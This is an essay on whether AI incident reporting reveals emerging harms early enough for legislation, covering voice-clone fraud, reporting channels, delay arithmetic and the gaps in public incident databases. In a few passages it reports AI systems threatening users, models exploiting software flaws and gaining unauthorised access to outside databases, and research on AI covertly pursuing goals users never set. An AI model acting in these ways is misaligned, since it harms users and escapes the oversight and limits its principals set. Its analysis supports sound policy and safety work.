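# Whether incident reporting detects emerging AI harms early enough to legislate

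## What incident reporting is and what counts as early enough

Incident reporting is the practice of sending accounts of harm, or of events that nearly ended in harm, to a body that can learn from them or act on them. Airlines, hospitals, drug makers and nuclear plant operators have done it for decades. Legislators are now extending it to artificial intelligence, and many of them expect it to guide legislation as well as help companies repair faulty products. They want governments to collect reports first and write rules once the reports show which harms are real, which works only if the reports arrive in time. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, includes helping policymakers understand emerging risks among the aims of its *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*.

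Voice-clone fraud shows that the first official count of a harm can come years after the first case. In March 2019 criminals used software to imitate the voice of a German chief executive and persuaded the head of the company's British subsidiary to send them €220,000, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO's Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019). Four years later the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2023) warned that a scammer could copy a grandchild's voice from a short audio clip. The FBI announced its first separate count of AI-related complaints on April 6, 2026, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. The count, 22,364 complaints, appears in a new section of the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The report's three-year tables for people over 60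 mark AI-related complaints as not captured in 2023 and 2024. Seven years after the British case, the FBI therefore had only one year of data, which could not show how fast such complaints were growing.

### What counts as an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which someone alleges that an AI system caused, or nearly caused, harm. That is the broad sense of the term, and narrower ones are in use. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, which they wrote for the OECD, require actual harm. The development, use or malfunction of an AI system must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

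- injury to people's health, including their mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- a violation of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

Perset and Aranda put near misses in a separate class called AI hazards. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), and add that there was no consensus definition as of July 2025.

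The difference between these definitions affects which events are counted as incidents. In a comment on the FTC's 2023 alert, a reader described hanging up on a caller who sounded just like the reader's grandson. If the voice was a clone, Wei and Heim would count the call as an incident, but Perset and Aranda would call it a hazard. Such a call also leaves no financial loss to claim. Some legal duties to report apply only to serious harm, such as a death, so they leave out the near misses and small losses that may come first.

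### Who reports, to whom and why

A reporting regime is the set of rules and bodies that determine who reports which harms, to whom and by when, and who may see the reports. Evidence about AI harms comes mainly through four channels.

Volunteers or researchers build public incident collections, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, mostly from news stories. Nobody is required to contribute. Contributors want a lasting record of failures, and some also want to influence policy. The OECD's monitor, for example, is meant to supply evidence for policy discussions, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

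Mandatory filings are reports that the law requires companies to make to a regulator. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the existing duties as narrow. The EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems and the general-purpose models that it classes as posing systemic risk. California's law, and New York's from 2027, require a handful of frontier developers to report catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control. None of the three laws requires the reports to be made public.

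Officials learn most of what they know about AI-enabled scams from victims' complaints to the police, a consumer agency or an online complaint centre. These scams are frauds in which AI produces the voice, image, text or false identity. Victims usually want their money back or the offender stopped, and a prompt complaint can help the FBI's recovery team try to get a payment back.

Hotlines and online platforms handle a different kind of harm, chiefly sexual images. Members of the public report to hotlines, and platforms pass on what their staff and software find. US law requires platforms to report any child sexual abuse material (CSAM) they become aware of. These channels also receive synthetic sexual abuse imagery, meaning AI-generated or AI-altered sexual images of children, or of real adults who did not consent. In 2025 the FBI referred more than 5,700 submissions about the sexual extortion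 of minors to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which runs the main US hotline, so one case can appear in both organizations' files.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compared mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting and judged each inadequate alone. It found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. Another weakness of most of the channels above is that the authority waits for a doctor, a victim or a company to report an incident. Drug regulators call this spontaneous reporting. The alternative is active surveillance, in which investigators look for harm themselves in records, surveys or searches.

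### The chain from harm to law

Seven steps lead from a new kind of harm to a statute:

1. The harm occurs.
2. Someone notices it.
3. Someone recognises AI as a cause.
4. Someone files a report.
5. An analyst sees a pattern in the reports.
6. Legislators draft a bill.
7. The law takes effect.

The second step is easy when money vanishes from an account, but much harder when a credit-scoring model gives lower scores to everyone in certain postcodes. Mengesha and colleagues use the credit-scoring case as an example of harm that may go unnoticed as a pattern.

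Even victims who know they have been cheated can find it hard to recognise that AI was involved. The family-emergency call is an old scam in which the caller usually poses as a police officer or some other authority, as MPR News' *That panicky call from a relative?* (2023) recounted. When the caller uses a cloned voice, the victim may still describe the event simply as a scam call. One reader of the FTC's alert asked in a comment what AI stood for. The FBI compares AI-related investment losses with all investment fraud and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. Experts have the same trouble. After the 2019 fraud, an official at Europol, the European police agency, told The Wall Street Journal that it was unclear whether this was the first such attack. Earlier victims might have kept silent, or the authorities might have missed the technology.

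Cases drop out at each of these steps, and the losses multiply. Suppose victims notice half of all cases, recognise AI in half of those and report half of what remains, and the office receiving the reports files half of them under the right heading. One case in sixteen then reaches the analyst. The delays at each step also add up, and they continue long after the last report has come in.

The total delay has two parts. Detection lag is the time from when a kind of harm first occurs until someone able to act recognises it as a pattern. Legislative lag is the time from that recognition until a law is in force. The boundary between them is partly a matter of judgement. For voice cloning, the detection lag was four years if recognition came with the FTC's warning, and seven if it came with the FBI's count. Both figures are minimums, because the 2019 case may not have been the first. The FTC's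 alert contained no number of cases, so an agency can evidently recognise a danger well before it can measure it.

Better reporting can shorten only the detection lag. Legislators may still fail to act on clear evidence for years. But an agency with standing powers, meaning legal authority it already holds, can act on a new harm without a new statute. For example, telephone fraud is already a crime, even when the caller uses a synthetic voice.

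### What a count of reports can and cannot tell

The reporting rate is the share of real cases that anyone reports. It is very low for ordinary consumer fraud. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) used surveys from 2005, 2011 and 2017 and found that 4.8 percent of victims had complained to a government agency or to a Better Business Bureau, a private body that takes consumer complaints. About 45 percent had complained to somebody outside their family and friends, most often the seller. Complaint rates hardly moved between the three surveys, and a low but steady rate still lets an analyst see a trend. If the rate changes, the trend can mislead, because a simpler complaint form or a burst of news coverage can push up the count with no change in the amount of fraud.

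Reporting bias is a systematic difference between the cases people report and the cases that occur. Anderson found that around 20 percent of debt-relief fraud victims complained to an agency or a Better Business Bureau, compared with less than 1 percent of weight-loss fraud victims. With 1,000 victims of each, officials would hear from about 200 of the first group and fewer than 10 of the second, and might well conclude that weight-loss fraud was a minor problem. The FBI notes that shame also reduces reports of sexual extortion. Gradual harms are underreported too. Simon Mylius, a researcher affiliated with MIT, told Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, that privacy problems and the erosion of rights are less obvious in any single incident, although they add up.

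Exposure is the number of people, uses or attempts that could have led to the harm. A beach with ten rescues on a hot Sunday may be safer than one with two rescues on a cold Monday, because many more people were swimming. Mengesha and colleagues estimated the number of conversations in which US users raised suicide or self-harm with a chatbot and it encouraged them or failed to discourage them. Their estimate rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But all conversations in which users sought support on these subjects rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from 60 percent to about 33 percent. These estimates are rough, because they extend OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot, but they show why a rising count alone does not mean that a technology is becoming more dangerous. For deliberate attacks, exposure is usually unknown, because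 scammers do not report how many people they tried to deceive.

A signal is a pattern in reports that suggests a new or growing harm and calls for investigation. If five people who ate at the same restaurant fall ill, a health inspector has reason to visit, though the restaurant may not be to blame. People can detect a signal only if someone has thought of the right category. Mengesha and colleagues accept that their method, which starts from a precisely worded question about a known harm, will not identify new mechanisms of harm.

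### The test of "early enough"

Incident reports come early enough for legislation if a law begun when the signal appeared would take effect in time to prevent most of the harm. This test does not depend on what the legislature actually does. If legislators ignore a clear, timely signal for five years, the failure is theirs, and the reporting still counts as early enough.

Whether incident reporting is early enough depends heavily on how the harm develops. Suppose a harm would last ten years without intervention, the signal appears after two years, and the law takes three more. If the number of cases is the same every year, half the harm has already happened when the law arrives, and the reporting came slightly too late. If the harm instead comes in a burst around one election and ends within three years, a law that arrives after five years prevents none of it.

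When a harm is growing fast, the share of cases that can still be prevented makes reporting look better than it should, so the number of people already hurt should be given too. Suppose there are 100 cases in the first year and the number doubles every year. There have been 300 cases when the signal appears and 3,100 when the law takes effect, and there would be 102,300 by the end of the tenth year. About 97 percent of the harm still lies ahead when the law takes effect, so the reporting easily counts as early enough, even though the number of victims has grown tenfold since the signal. The share is also an upper limit on what the law can prevent. A law seldom stops every case it covers, and a ban on a tool achieves less once the tool has been widely copied.

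This standard is harder to meet than the ones people usually apply to incident reporting. Wei and Heim distinguish two goals, safety learning and accountability, and find that few systems serve both, because the goals call for opposite designs. Companies will not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. Neither goal requires a report to arrive in time for a new law. An engineer can often correct a fault after one well-described case, and a prosecutor can use a years-old report if the conduct was already illegal and the evidence survives.

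The report of the 2019 fraud served some of these purposes better than others. It was immediately useful to other companies. The British executive had become suspicious when a later call came from an Austrian number, and any finance department could learn from this to check the number and call back. The report was less useful to the police, whose investigation identified no suspect. A legislator who read about the case in 2019 would have learned that the crime was possible, but the victim's insurer had seen no other claim of the kind, and nobody could say how many more cases there were or whether the number was rising.

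## The case for waiting for evidence and the case against

A legislator who drafts a law after seeing only the first few cases of a new harm may get it wrong, but more people may be harmed while the legislator waits for evidence. Which risk is greater depends largely on how fast the harm grows, how many victims report it and how hard a bad law is to undo.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on the most capable general-purpose AI systems to which more than 100 experts contributed. These systems change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. If a government acts too early, it may adopt useless or even harmful measures that are hard to remove, but waiting for conclusive evidence leaves people unprotected in the meantime.

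The first edition, from 2025, described the two risks differently. It said that early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary", so the main danger of acting early was wasted effort. It treated waiting as the greater danger, because a sudden leap in AI capabilities might make it impossible to reduce the risk at all (quoted in Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*).

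The dilemma also applies to harms that are already happening. Bengio and colleagues consider it well documented that criminals use AI for scams, blackmail and sexual images made without consent, but they find little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are. Legislators can therefore know that a harm exists without knowing whether it is big enough to need a new law.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of California's frontier AI law for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the dilemma in almost the same terms. The agreement adds little weight, since Clare and Singer worked on both reports. The study adds that some risks stopped being hypothetical in the year after the law passed. AI models found and exploited unknown software flaws, for example, and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, so the evidence that waiting produced in this case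 consisted of actual intrusions.

### Collingridge's dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) as the dilemma of control. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his statement that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

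Croy (1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see the damage, but so much else depended on the car that changing it meant changing many other things too.

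*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) discusses this dilemma alongside the "pacing problem", the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. The two problems are separate, because a parliament that could pass a law overnight would have no pacing problem but would still have to choose between acting in ignorance and acting on a technology that had become hard to change. Open-weight AI models are an extreme example of a technology that is hard to change. Their developers publish the trained model for anyone to download, and Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall it after release.

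Collingridge's answer to the dilemma was to make decisions that are easy to correct, so that people discover a mistake quickly and spend little on finding and undoing it. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. He also wanted societies to keep several technical options open and to keep monitoring technologies after they became established. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with this answer. The answer applies to laws as well as to machines, since a law with an expiry date is easier to correct than a permanent one. Incident reporting is one way of discovering mistakes.

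Croy objects that nobody can know early on what such caution will cost. In 1908 people lacked the foresight and the instruments to monitor air pollution, so they could not have worked out the cost of monitoring it. Reporting systems have a similar weakness, as the FBI's late start in counting AI-related complaints showed. But Croy also thinks Collingridge exaggerated our ignorance. Predictability varies, and the effects of the electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of the first cars. AI-enabled scams are more like the electric car because investigators already know how fraud works, but the dilemma is worse for harms with no close precedent.

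### Laws that produce evidence

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI models. Newsom wanted an approach based on "empirical evidence and science", and asked three academics to lead the work that became the California report. In that report, Bommasani and colleagues took a broad view of what counts as evidence. They argue that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. They would let legislators use simulations, deliberate attempts to make a system fail, and the histories of other industries, as well as records of harm.

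Their main answer to the dilemma is that the first laws should produce evidence for later ones. They recommend that companies disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders be free to test models, and that governments collect reports of harm after release. Such reporting, in their view, lets a regulator learn of harms that nobody anticipated. It is also fairly cheap for companies, which have to report only when something goes wrong. The agencies that receive the reports may already have the authority to act on them. Singer and colleagues present SB 53, which California passed in 2025, as an attempt to ease the dilemma in this way, and expect other laws to follow it.

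Bommasani and colleagues value incident reports for revealing harms that nobody anticipated. But they recommend starting with a short list of tightly defined harms, because overly broad criteria in other fields have buried useful reports under irrelevant ones. A short list tends to exclude unanticipated harms, and they suggest reviewing it regularly and letting users report voluntarily alongside the companies. User reports help only if users recognise what has happened to them.

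One of Bommasani and colleagues' arguments for acting early is that the best time to act can pass, as it did in internet security. A 1976 article documented 339 computer-related crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000, and suggested ways to improve security. In 1988 a student's experimental program, the Morris worm, spread to between 5 and 10 percent of all computers on the internet within a day. The student was convicted under an existing law, but the internet's security weaknesses remained, and by the time it had become a commercial network they were too deeply built in to remove. The case also shows the limits of incident records, since policymakers responded to individual incidents without changing the internet's design.

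### When a demand for evidence becomes a reason for delay

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) agrees that policymaking needs evidence but objects to requiring a great deal of it before passing any regulation. Its targets include Newsom's veto and a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, who wanted a high standard of evidence for policies that commit a government heavily. It also criticises the article for leaving out the industry ties of five of its authors. A note added later said that several authors had unlisted affiliations. Those ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but they don't determine whether its argument is right.

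One argument against waiting for evidence is that the available evidence is biased. Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in February 2023, and the company fixed the fault without publishing a report on its cause. Some harms are also much harder to measure than others. A good safety record can mislead too. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it broke apart on the tenth, so an incident collection made after the ninth would have contained no disaster.

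Their other reason is that industries called for more research to put off regulation in the disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Bommasani and colleagues describe the tobacco case similarly. Researchers had strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, and the companies' own studies confirmed the harm, but the first US regulation came in 1966 and required a single line of warning on each pack. Better reporting would have done little to shorten that delay, because the companies were disputing evidence that already existed.

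Casper and colleagues then separate two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, much as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. Process regulation governs how developers go about their work, and is more like requiring a nutrition label. They argue that a lack of evidence can justify delaying substantive regulation but is a reason to introduce process regulation sooner. They list 15 process rules that would produce evidence, including incident reporting. When they compared six countries and the EU in February 2025, only the EU had enacted a duty to report incidents.

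The two sides agree on more than the dispute suggests. Four months later Bommasani was a lead writer of the California report, which recommends several of the same measures. Both sides would require reports now, and both accept that weak evidence can justify delaying a ban. They disagree mostly about how much evidence a ban needs.

Casper and colleagues are less convincing on the downsides of process rules. They call the downside of registering large AI models negligible because it is only paperwork, and weigh it against all the risks that AI poses to society. The fair comparison is with the part of those risks that registration would remove, which may be small. They also argue that process rules would lead to heavier ones only if the new evidence persuaded policymakers. But reports gathered under a process rule can be biased too, and a biased count can mislead policymakers.

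Some laws do not depend on a count of incidents. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study that questioned experts on European AI policy in several rounds, one respondent argued that regulation exists to set out the values that technology must respect. A parliament that bans synthetic sexual images of children on those grounds does not need to know how fast their number is growing, though it would still want to know when deciding how much to spend on enforcement.

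### The arithmetic of delay

A simple model shows how much waiting can cost. Assume that a new harm begins with one case and that the total number of cases doubles every *d* months. After *t* months the total is 2^(*t*/*d*). If people report a share *p* of the cases, an office will have received *k* reports when there have been about *k*/*p* cases. That happens after

*t* = *d* × log₂(*k*/*p*) months.

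If a law then takes another *T* months, the total doubles *T*/*d* more times before the law is in force:

total cases = (*k*/*p*) × 2^(*T*/*d*).

Suppose an office recognises a signal after five reports, and a legislature needs 24 months to act. Suppose also that 5 percent of cases are reported, close to the 4.8 percent that Anderson's surveys found for consumer fraud. If cases double every 3 months, the fifth report arrives after about 20 months, when there have been 100 cases. The total doubles eight more times while the legislature works, and reaches 25,600. The table compares this with full reporting and with a harm that doubles only every 24 months.

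| Doubling time | Reporting rate | Fifth report arrives after | Cases by then | Cases when the law takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5% | 20 months | 100 | 25,600 |
| 3 months | 100% | 7 months | 5 | 1,280 |
| 24 months | 5% | 13 years | 100 | 200 |
| 24 months | 100% | 4.6 years | 5 | 10 |

Full reporting cuts the final number of cases to a twentieth whether the harm grows fast or slowly. The 24-month legislative lag multiplies the cases by 256 when growth is fast but only by 2 when it is slow. A legislature facing the fast harm could match the benefit of full reporting by passing its law in 11 months instead of 24. With the slow harm, even an instant law would only halve the total, and the greater failure is the 13 years it took to notice the problem.

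Faster filing achieves much less than either of these changes. If companies must report within 3 days instead of 15, a law against the fast-growing harm takes effect 12 days sooner, when there are about 9 percent fewer cases. Cutting six months from the legislative lag reduces cases by 75 percent. *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* (2026) also finds timing important, using a different model. Starting to intervene a year earlier reduced the simulated burden on society by about 64 percent, compared with 30 percent for more efficient enforcement. Both figures come from the model's assumptions, not from records of harm.

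The time it takes to legislate is a reason to pass reporting laws early. If a government has no reporting system when a harm begins, it may need one law to collect evidence and another to act on it, so it waits through the legislative lag twice. The delay is also a reason to settle some arguments in advance. Legislators who disagree about whether a danger will appear can still agree on what to do if it does, so that much of the debate is over before the evidence arrives.

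The model is too simple in several ways. First, no harm doubles for ever. If only 10,000 people are vulnerable to a particular scam, the total can never reach 25,600. Even then, nearly all of them may already have been victims by the time a law arrives after 44 months. Growth can also slow because banks, companies or the public respond to early warnings, in which case legislative delay does less damage than the model implies.

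Reporting rates change as well. If cases double over a year while publicity raises the reporting rate from 5 to 20 percent, the number of reports grows eightfold. The harm then seems to double every 4 months when it actually doubles every 12. An analyst who relied on the number of reports would greatly overestimate the urgency.

The number of reports needed for a signal depends on how common similar harms already are. Five reports of a previously unknown injury might be enough. But if an office already receives about 1,000 reports of ordinary scam calls a month, chance alone will often move that figure by 30 or more, and five extra reports of calls with cloned voices would go unnoticed. If about 63 extra reports in a month were needed to stand out, 5 percent of cases were reported, and cases doubled every 3 months, the signal would come after about 38 months and 6,100 cases. A separate category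 for AI helps by removing ordinary calls from the count, if victims can tell which calls used AI.

### The cost of a wrong law

A mistaken law also harms people, but they are harder to identify. If a rule keeps a useful product off the market, the people it would have helped seldom know what they have lost and have nowhere to report it. Incident records therefore give legislators evidence of the technology's harms but not of the harms caused by restricting it.

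A law can also target the wrong thing. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of Matthijs Maas's work on AI governance, gives early regulation of cyberspace as an example of overreach. Maas is sceptical of bans on AI techniques, because many techniques have both good and bad uses or do not correspond to any identifiable harm. A ban on voice cloning, for instance, would take a tool away from people who have lost their speech. A weak law can also block a better one. Bommasani and colleagues recount that, in the tobacco case, federal rules overrode the stronger measures that some states wanted.

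One expert in the European study observed that the EU's AI Act took years to draft, yet many people still saw it as rushed and too early. When asked whether the EU's approach would hinder innovation, 19 percent of the panel thought it likely, 46 percent thought it unlikely, and the rest were neutral. These are opinions rather than measurements, but they don't support the assumption that early regulation must greatly hinder innovation.

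The same calculation can include false alarms. Suppose ten signals look alike after five reports, only one of them is a real and growing harm, and waiting for 50 reports would show which. Each law burdens society as much as 1,000 cases of the harm would, and the right law stops the harm completely once in force. The reporting rate is again 5 percent, and the legislative lag is 24 months.

If the real harm doubles every 3 months, passing all ten laws at once brings a total burden equivalent to 35,600 cases, with 10,000 for the laws and 25,600 for the people harmed before the laws take effect. Waiting for 50 reports avoids nine needless laws but raises the total to 257,000. If the harm doubles every 24 months, the legislature does better to wait, because the total is 3,000, compared with 10,200 for acting at once.

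The burden each law imposes matters as much as the speed of the harm. If an expiry date and a narrow scope reduced that burden from the equivalent of 1,000 cases to 100, acting on all ten signals would be better even for the slow harm, with a total of 1,200 against 2,100 for waiting. This applies Collingridge's advice to legislation, and it holds only if the lighter law still stops the harm. A duty to file reports imposes little burden and is easy to repeal, but it does not stop scammers from making calls.

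## What public collections of AI incidents record, miss and delay

Public collections of AI incidents developed without any law requiring reports, and for many legislators they are the nearest thing to an early-warning system. Three are widely used: the AI Incident Database (AIID), the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), and the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository. They depend on news stories, which accounts for much of what they miss and some of their delay.

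### How the collections gather entries

In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, Sean McGregor (2026), founder of the AI Incident Database (AIID), recalls starting work on it in late 2018 because aviation had a shared record of its failures and AI had none. To find the first entries, a research assistant took search terms from an existing set of links and read the promising results on the first three pages of each Google search, according to the AIID's *Initial Collection Methodology*. The same page warns that the database represents "public incidents", meaning those notorious enough for the popular or research press to cover. Anyone can now submit a report, usually a news article. An editor then decides whether it describes an alleged harm or near harm and whether it belongs with an incident already on file.

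A small number of people submit most of the reports to the AIID. In 2026 it held 1,460 incidents, and Mengesha and colleagues traced 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions to 123 named contributors. The rest came from an unknown number of anonymous contributors. Most contributors send in an article they happen to have read about an incident, though some also run searches. Agarwal and Nene (2025) found in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* that four named individuals had submitted about half of the incidents on file in May 2024. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) point out in *From Incidents to Insights* that the most frequent submitters are current or former AIID editors. Most other people submit a single report.

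The number of entries depends on how much time a small group can spare. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes the AIID's lower intake of reports in 2022 to limited data collection, not to a fall in incidents. An analyst who used 2022 as the baseline would have overstated the rise that followed ChatGPT's release in November of that year. The same caution applies to the AIID's total, which more than doubled between May 2024 and 2026.

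The AIM relies on software instead of volunteers. A commercial service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. The AIM takes the groups that mention AI, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, first from a summary and then article by article. If the articles in a group receive different labels, the group gets the most common one. The OECD reports around 10 incidents or hazards a day in one part of its description of the AIM and 30 in another. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, about ten times the AIID's total.

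Some of that difference comes from counting the same event more than once. The AIM adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. Software compares each new event with the ten most similar ones on file and can merge them, but duplicates still get through. A death can make the news again when the family sues, and again when the company settles, often months apart. The OECD also changed its sorting method in November 2024 and has been reclassifying older entries to match. Until that work is complete, a jump around that date may reflect the new method.

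Like the AIID, AIAAIC takes open submissions that editors check before publication. It held 905 entries in May 2024, when the AIID had 657. AIAAIC also accepts controversies that other definitions might exclude, such as a report that Adobe had trained an image generator on competitors' pictures. Agarwal and Nene found that the two databases shared only six data fields, so combining them takes a lot of work. AIAAIC gives some dates only to the month or year, which is too coarse to measure a harm that doubles every three months.

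### Six filters between a harm and an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass before it appears in a collection:

1. Detection: the harm takes a form that someone can notice.
2. Attribution: someone recognises it as a failure of AI.
3. Recording: someone makes a record, and the record survives.
4. Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. Capture: the collection picks up the report.
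6. Scope: the report fits the collection's definition of an incident.

Public collections of AI incidents capture some harms easily. In 2025, an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The harm was sudden, the detector's role was obvious, and the story was unusual enough to attract newspaper coverage. According to Mengesha and colleagues, events like this are the most likely to be included, especially if the victim speaks English, has resources and is willing to talk.

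Other harms may reach incident collections late or never. Cases of algorithmic bias may surface only through a lawsuit or an academic survey, and governments may suppress incidents related to terrorism. Slow harms to poor or remote communities are the least likely to be recorded, because often nobody with the means to complain knows what happened. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, add harms spread across a whole society, such as those from a recommendation system that amplifies misinformation. Individual victims may be unable to see such harms.

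The largest study of AI incidents involving children shows how reporting affects which harms legislators see. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,331 incidents, of which 1,143 came from the AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. A third concerned sexualised images or sexual exploitation. Only 79 concerned addiction or compulsive use, but Jiao and colleagues caution against concluding that dependence on AI is the smaller problem, since it builds up in private and rarely produces an event to report. Their sources are mostly in English, and they did not record where the incidents took place. Every account came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform rather than from a child. A legislator could fairly use this study to show that sexual images of children are a real and varied problem, but not to show whether that problem is bigger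 than chatbot dependence.

The news also favours novelty. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) criticises existing collections for leaning towards stories that are new, emotional or about a death. The paper focuses on AI systems that covertly pursue goals their users never set, and these cases are often too technical to make the news. The preference for novelty can also distort trends, with entries levelling off while the harm keeps growing. For example, the first school where pupils make fake nude pictures of classmates is national news, but the five-hundredth may not be reported. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys instead of incident reports once a harm has become that common.

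Companies could fill some of these gaps, since they see failures that never reach a journalist. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) checked whether they do so in one kind of compulsory disclosure, the filings in which companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must tell investors about risks that matter to the business. Of 9,001 incidents in the three collections, the study matched 1,901 to company filings from before and after the event. In half of these cases, the company had not mentioned that type of risk before the incident and did not mention it in its next filing. Companies reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents themselves.

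The gaps in the filings resemble the gaps in the news. Companies failed to mention the relevant risk for 33 percent of system failures, such as false output or a car that malfunctions, but for 98 percent of harms to society, such as disinformation and damage to the news media. These figures understate the omissions, because even a general sentence about that type of risk counted as a mention. The study also shares the collections' bias toward large, English-speaking companies, and it leaves out firms that do not file with the commission, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

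Deliberate misuse is difficult for a different reason: a story may establish that someone used AI without identifying whose system it was. Of the 9,001 incidents, 3,828 involved malicious use, and 1,706 of these have no organisation listed as supplier or deployer. A legislator can learn from those entries that a scam took place, but not whether a duty on a particular toolmaker would have prevented it.

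### One harm, several counts

Mengesha and colleagues ran into most of these problems when they searched the AIID and the AIM for cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in conversations with US users. They read the entries that a language model had picked out as matches, and their results depended heavily on what they counted.

| What was counted | 2024 | 2025 |
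|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AIM | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases in the AIM, without duplicates and composite stories | 1 | 3 |
| Matching entries in the AIID | 2 | 12 |
| AIID entries about individual cases | 2 | 6 |
| Harmful events that the language model attributed to the AIID entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |

The 77 entries reduce to three cases because several covered the same death or the lawsuit that followed it, and others were composite stories, meaning articles about a general pattern, such as chatbots responding badly to people in distress. The individual cases rose from one to three, too few to establish any trend, but a legislator who saw only the matching entries would think the problem had grown almost tenfold in a year.

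The very wide range in the last row comes almost entirely from two AIID entries. One was about an OpenAI statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other was about an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote various harms. The model turned these general statements into thousands of harmful events. Human editing had kept duplicates out of the AIID, but it could not make an entry about a company's statistic comparable with an entry about a death.

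Even a careful editor has to decide somewhat arbitrarily what counts as one incident. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It could be counted as one incident or as a separate incident for every family. A faulty translation system or chatbot raises the same question on a larger scale, since it can repeat one mistake with thousands of users. The AIID treats near-identical cases as "variants" of a known incident, which keeps the database readable but makes the number of incidents a poor guide to the number of victims.

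The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts AIM reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage instead of raw totals. Some shares rise, some fall, and some come and go. But a theme's share can shrink while its number of victims grows, because another subject has attracted more attention.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tries to correct AIID counts for reporting delays, growing use of AI and bursts of publicity. Nobody records how often people use deepfake software, so the paper estimates use from the number of stars, a kind of public bookmark, that programmers had given to eight leading open-source projects, halving the weight of old stars every 24 months. It uses Google searches for "deepfake" to adjust for publicity. Stars are weak evidence of use, since one scammer with one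 program can make thousands of clips.

Abraham and colleagues concluded that neither their model nor any similar one was good enough to determine risk. They propose that experts review the corrected figures and place each harm in one of six phases, from no known cases through rapid expansion to rare and under control. Public health agencies made similar judgements during the COVID-19 pandemic, when case counts were incomplete. A legislator relying on such a judgement would be acting on informed opinion, which may be enough to justify an inquiry or a reporting duty.

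### How late the entries are

Allmendinger and colleagues provide the broadest measurement of delay. The date under which a database listed an incident came a median of 117 days after the harm began, among records that gave both dates. The gap was 5 days or less for a quarter of these incidents and 485 days or more for another quarter. Many of the short gaps probably come from sudden events such as crashes, and many of the long ones from harms that emerged through investigations or lawsuits.

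The figure of 117 days is approximate and may be too high or too low. If a source said only that a harm began in 2023, the researchers used January 1, which can lengthen the gap by almost a year. But an entry may have appeared in the database after its listed date, in which case the public waited longer. Some harms have no known start date. In the Dutch scandal, Paeth and colleagues could not establish when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use.

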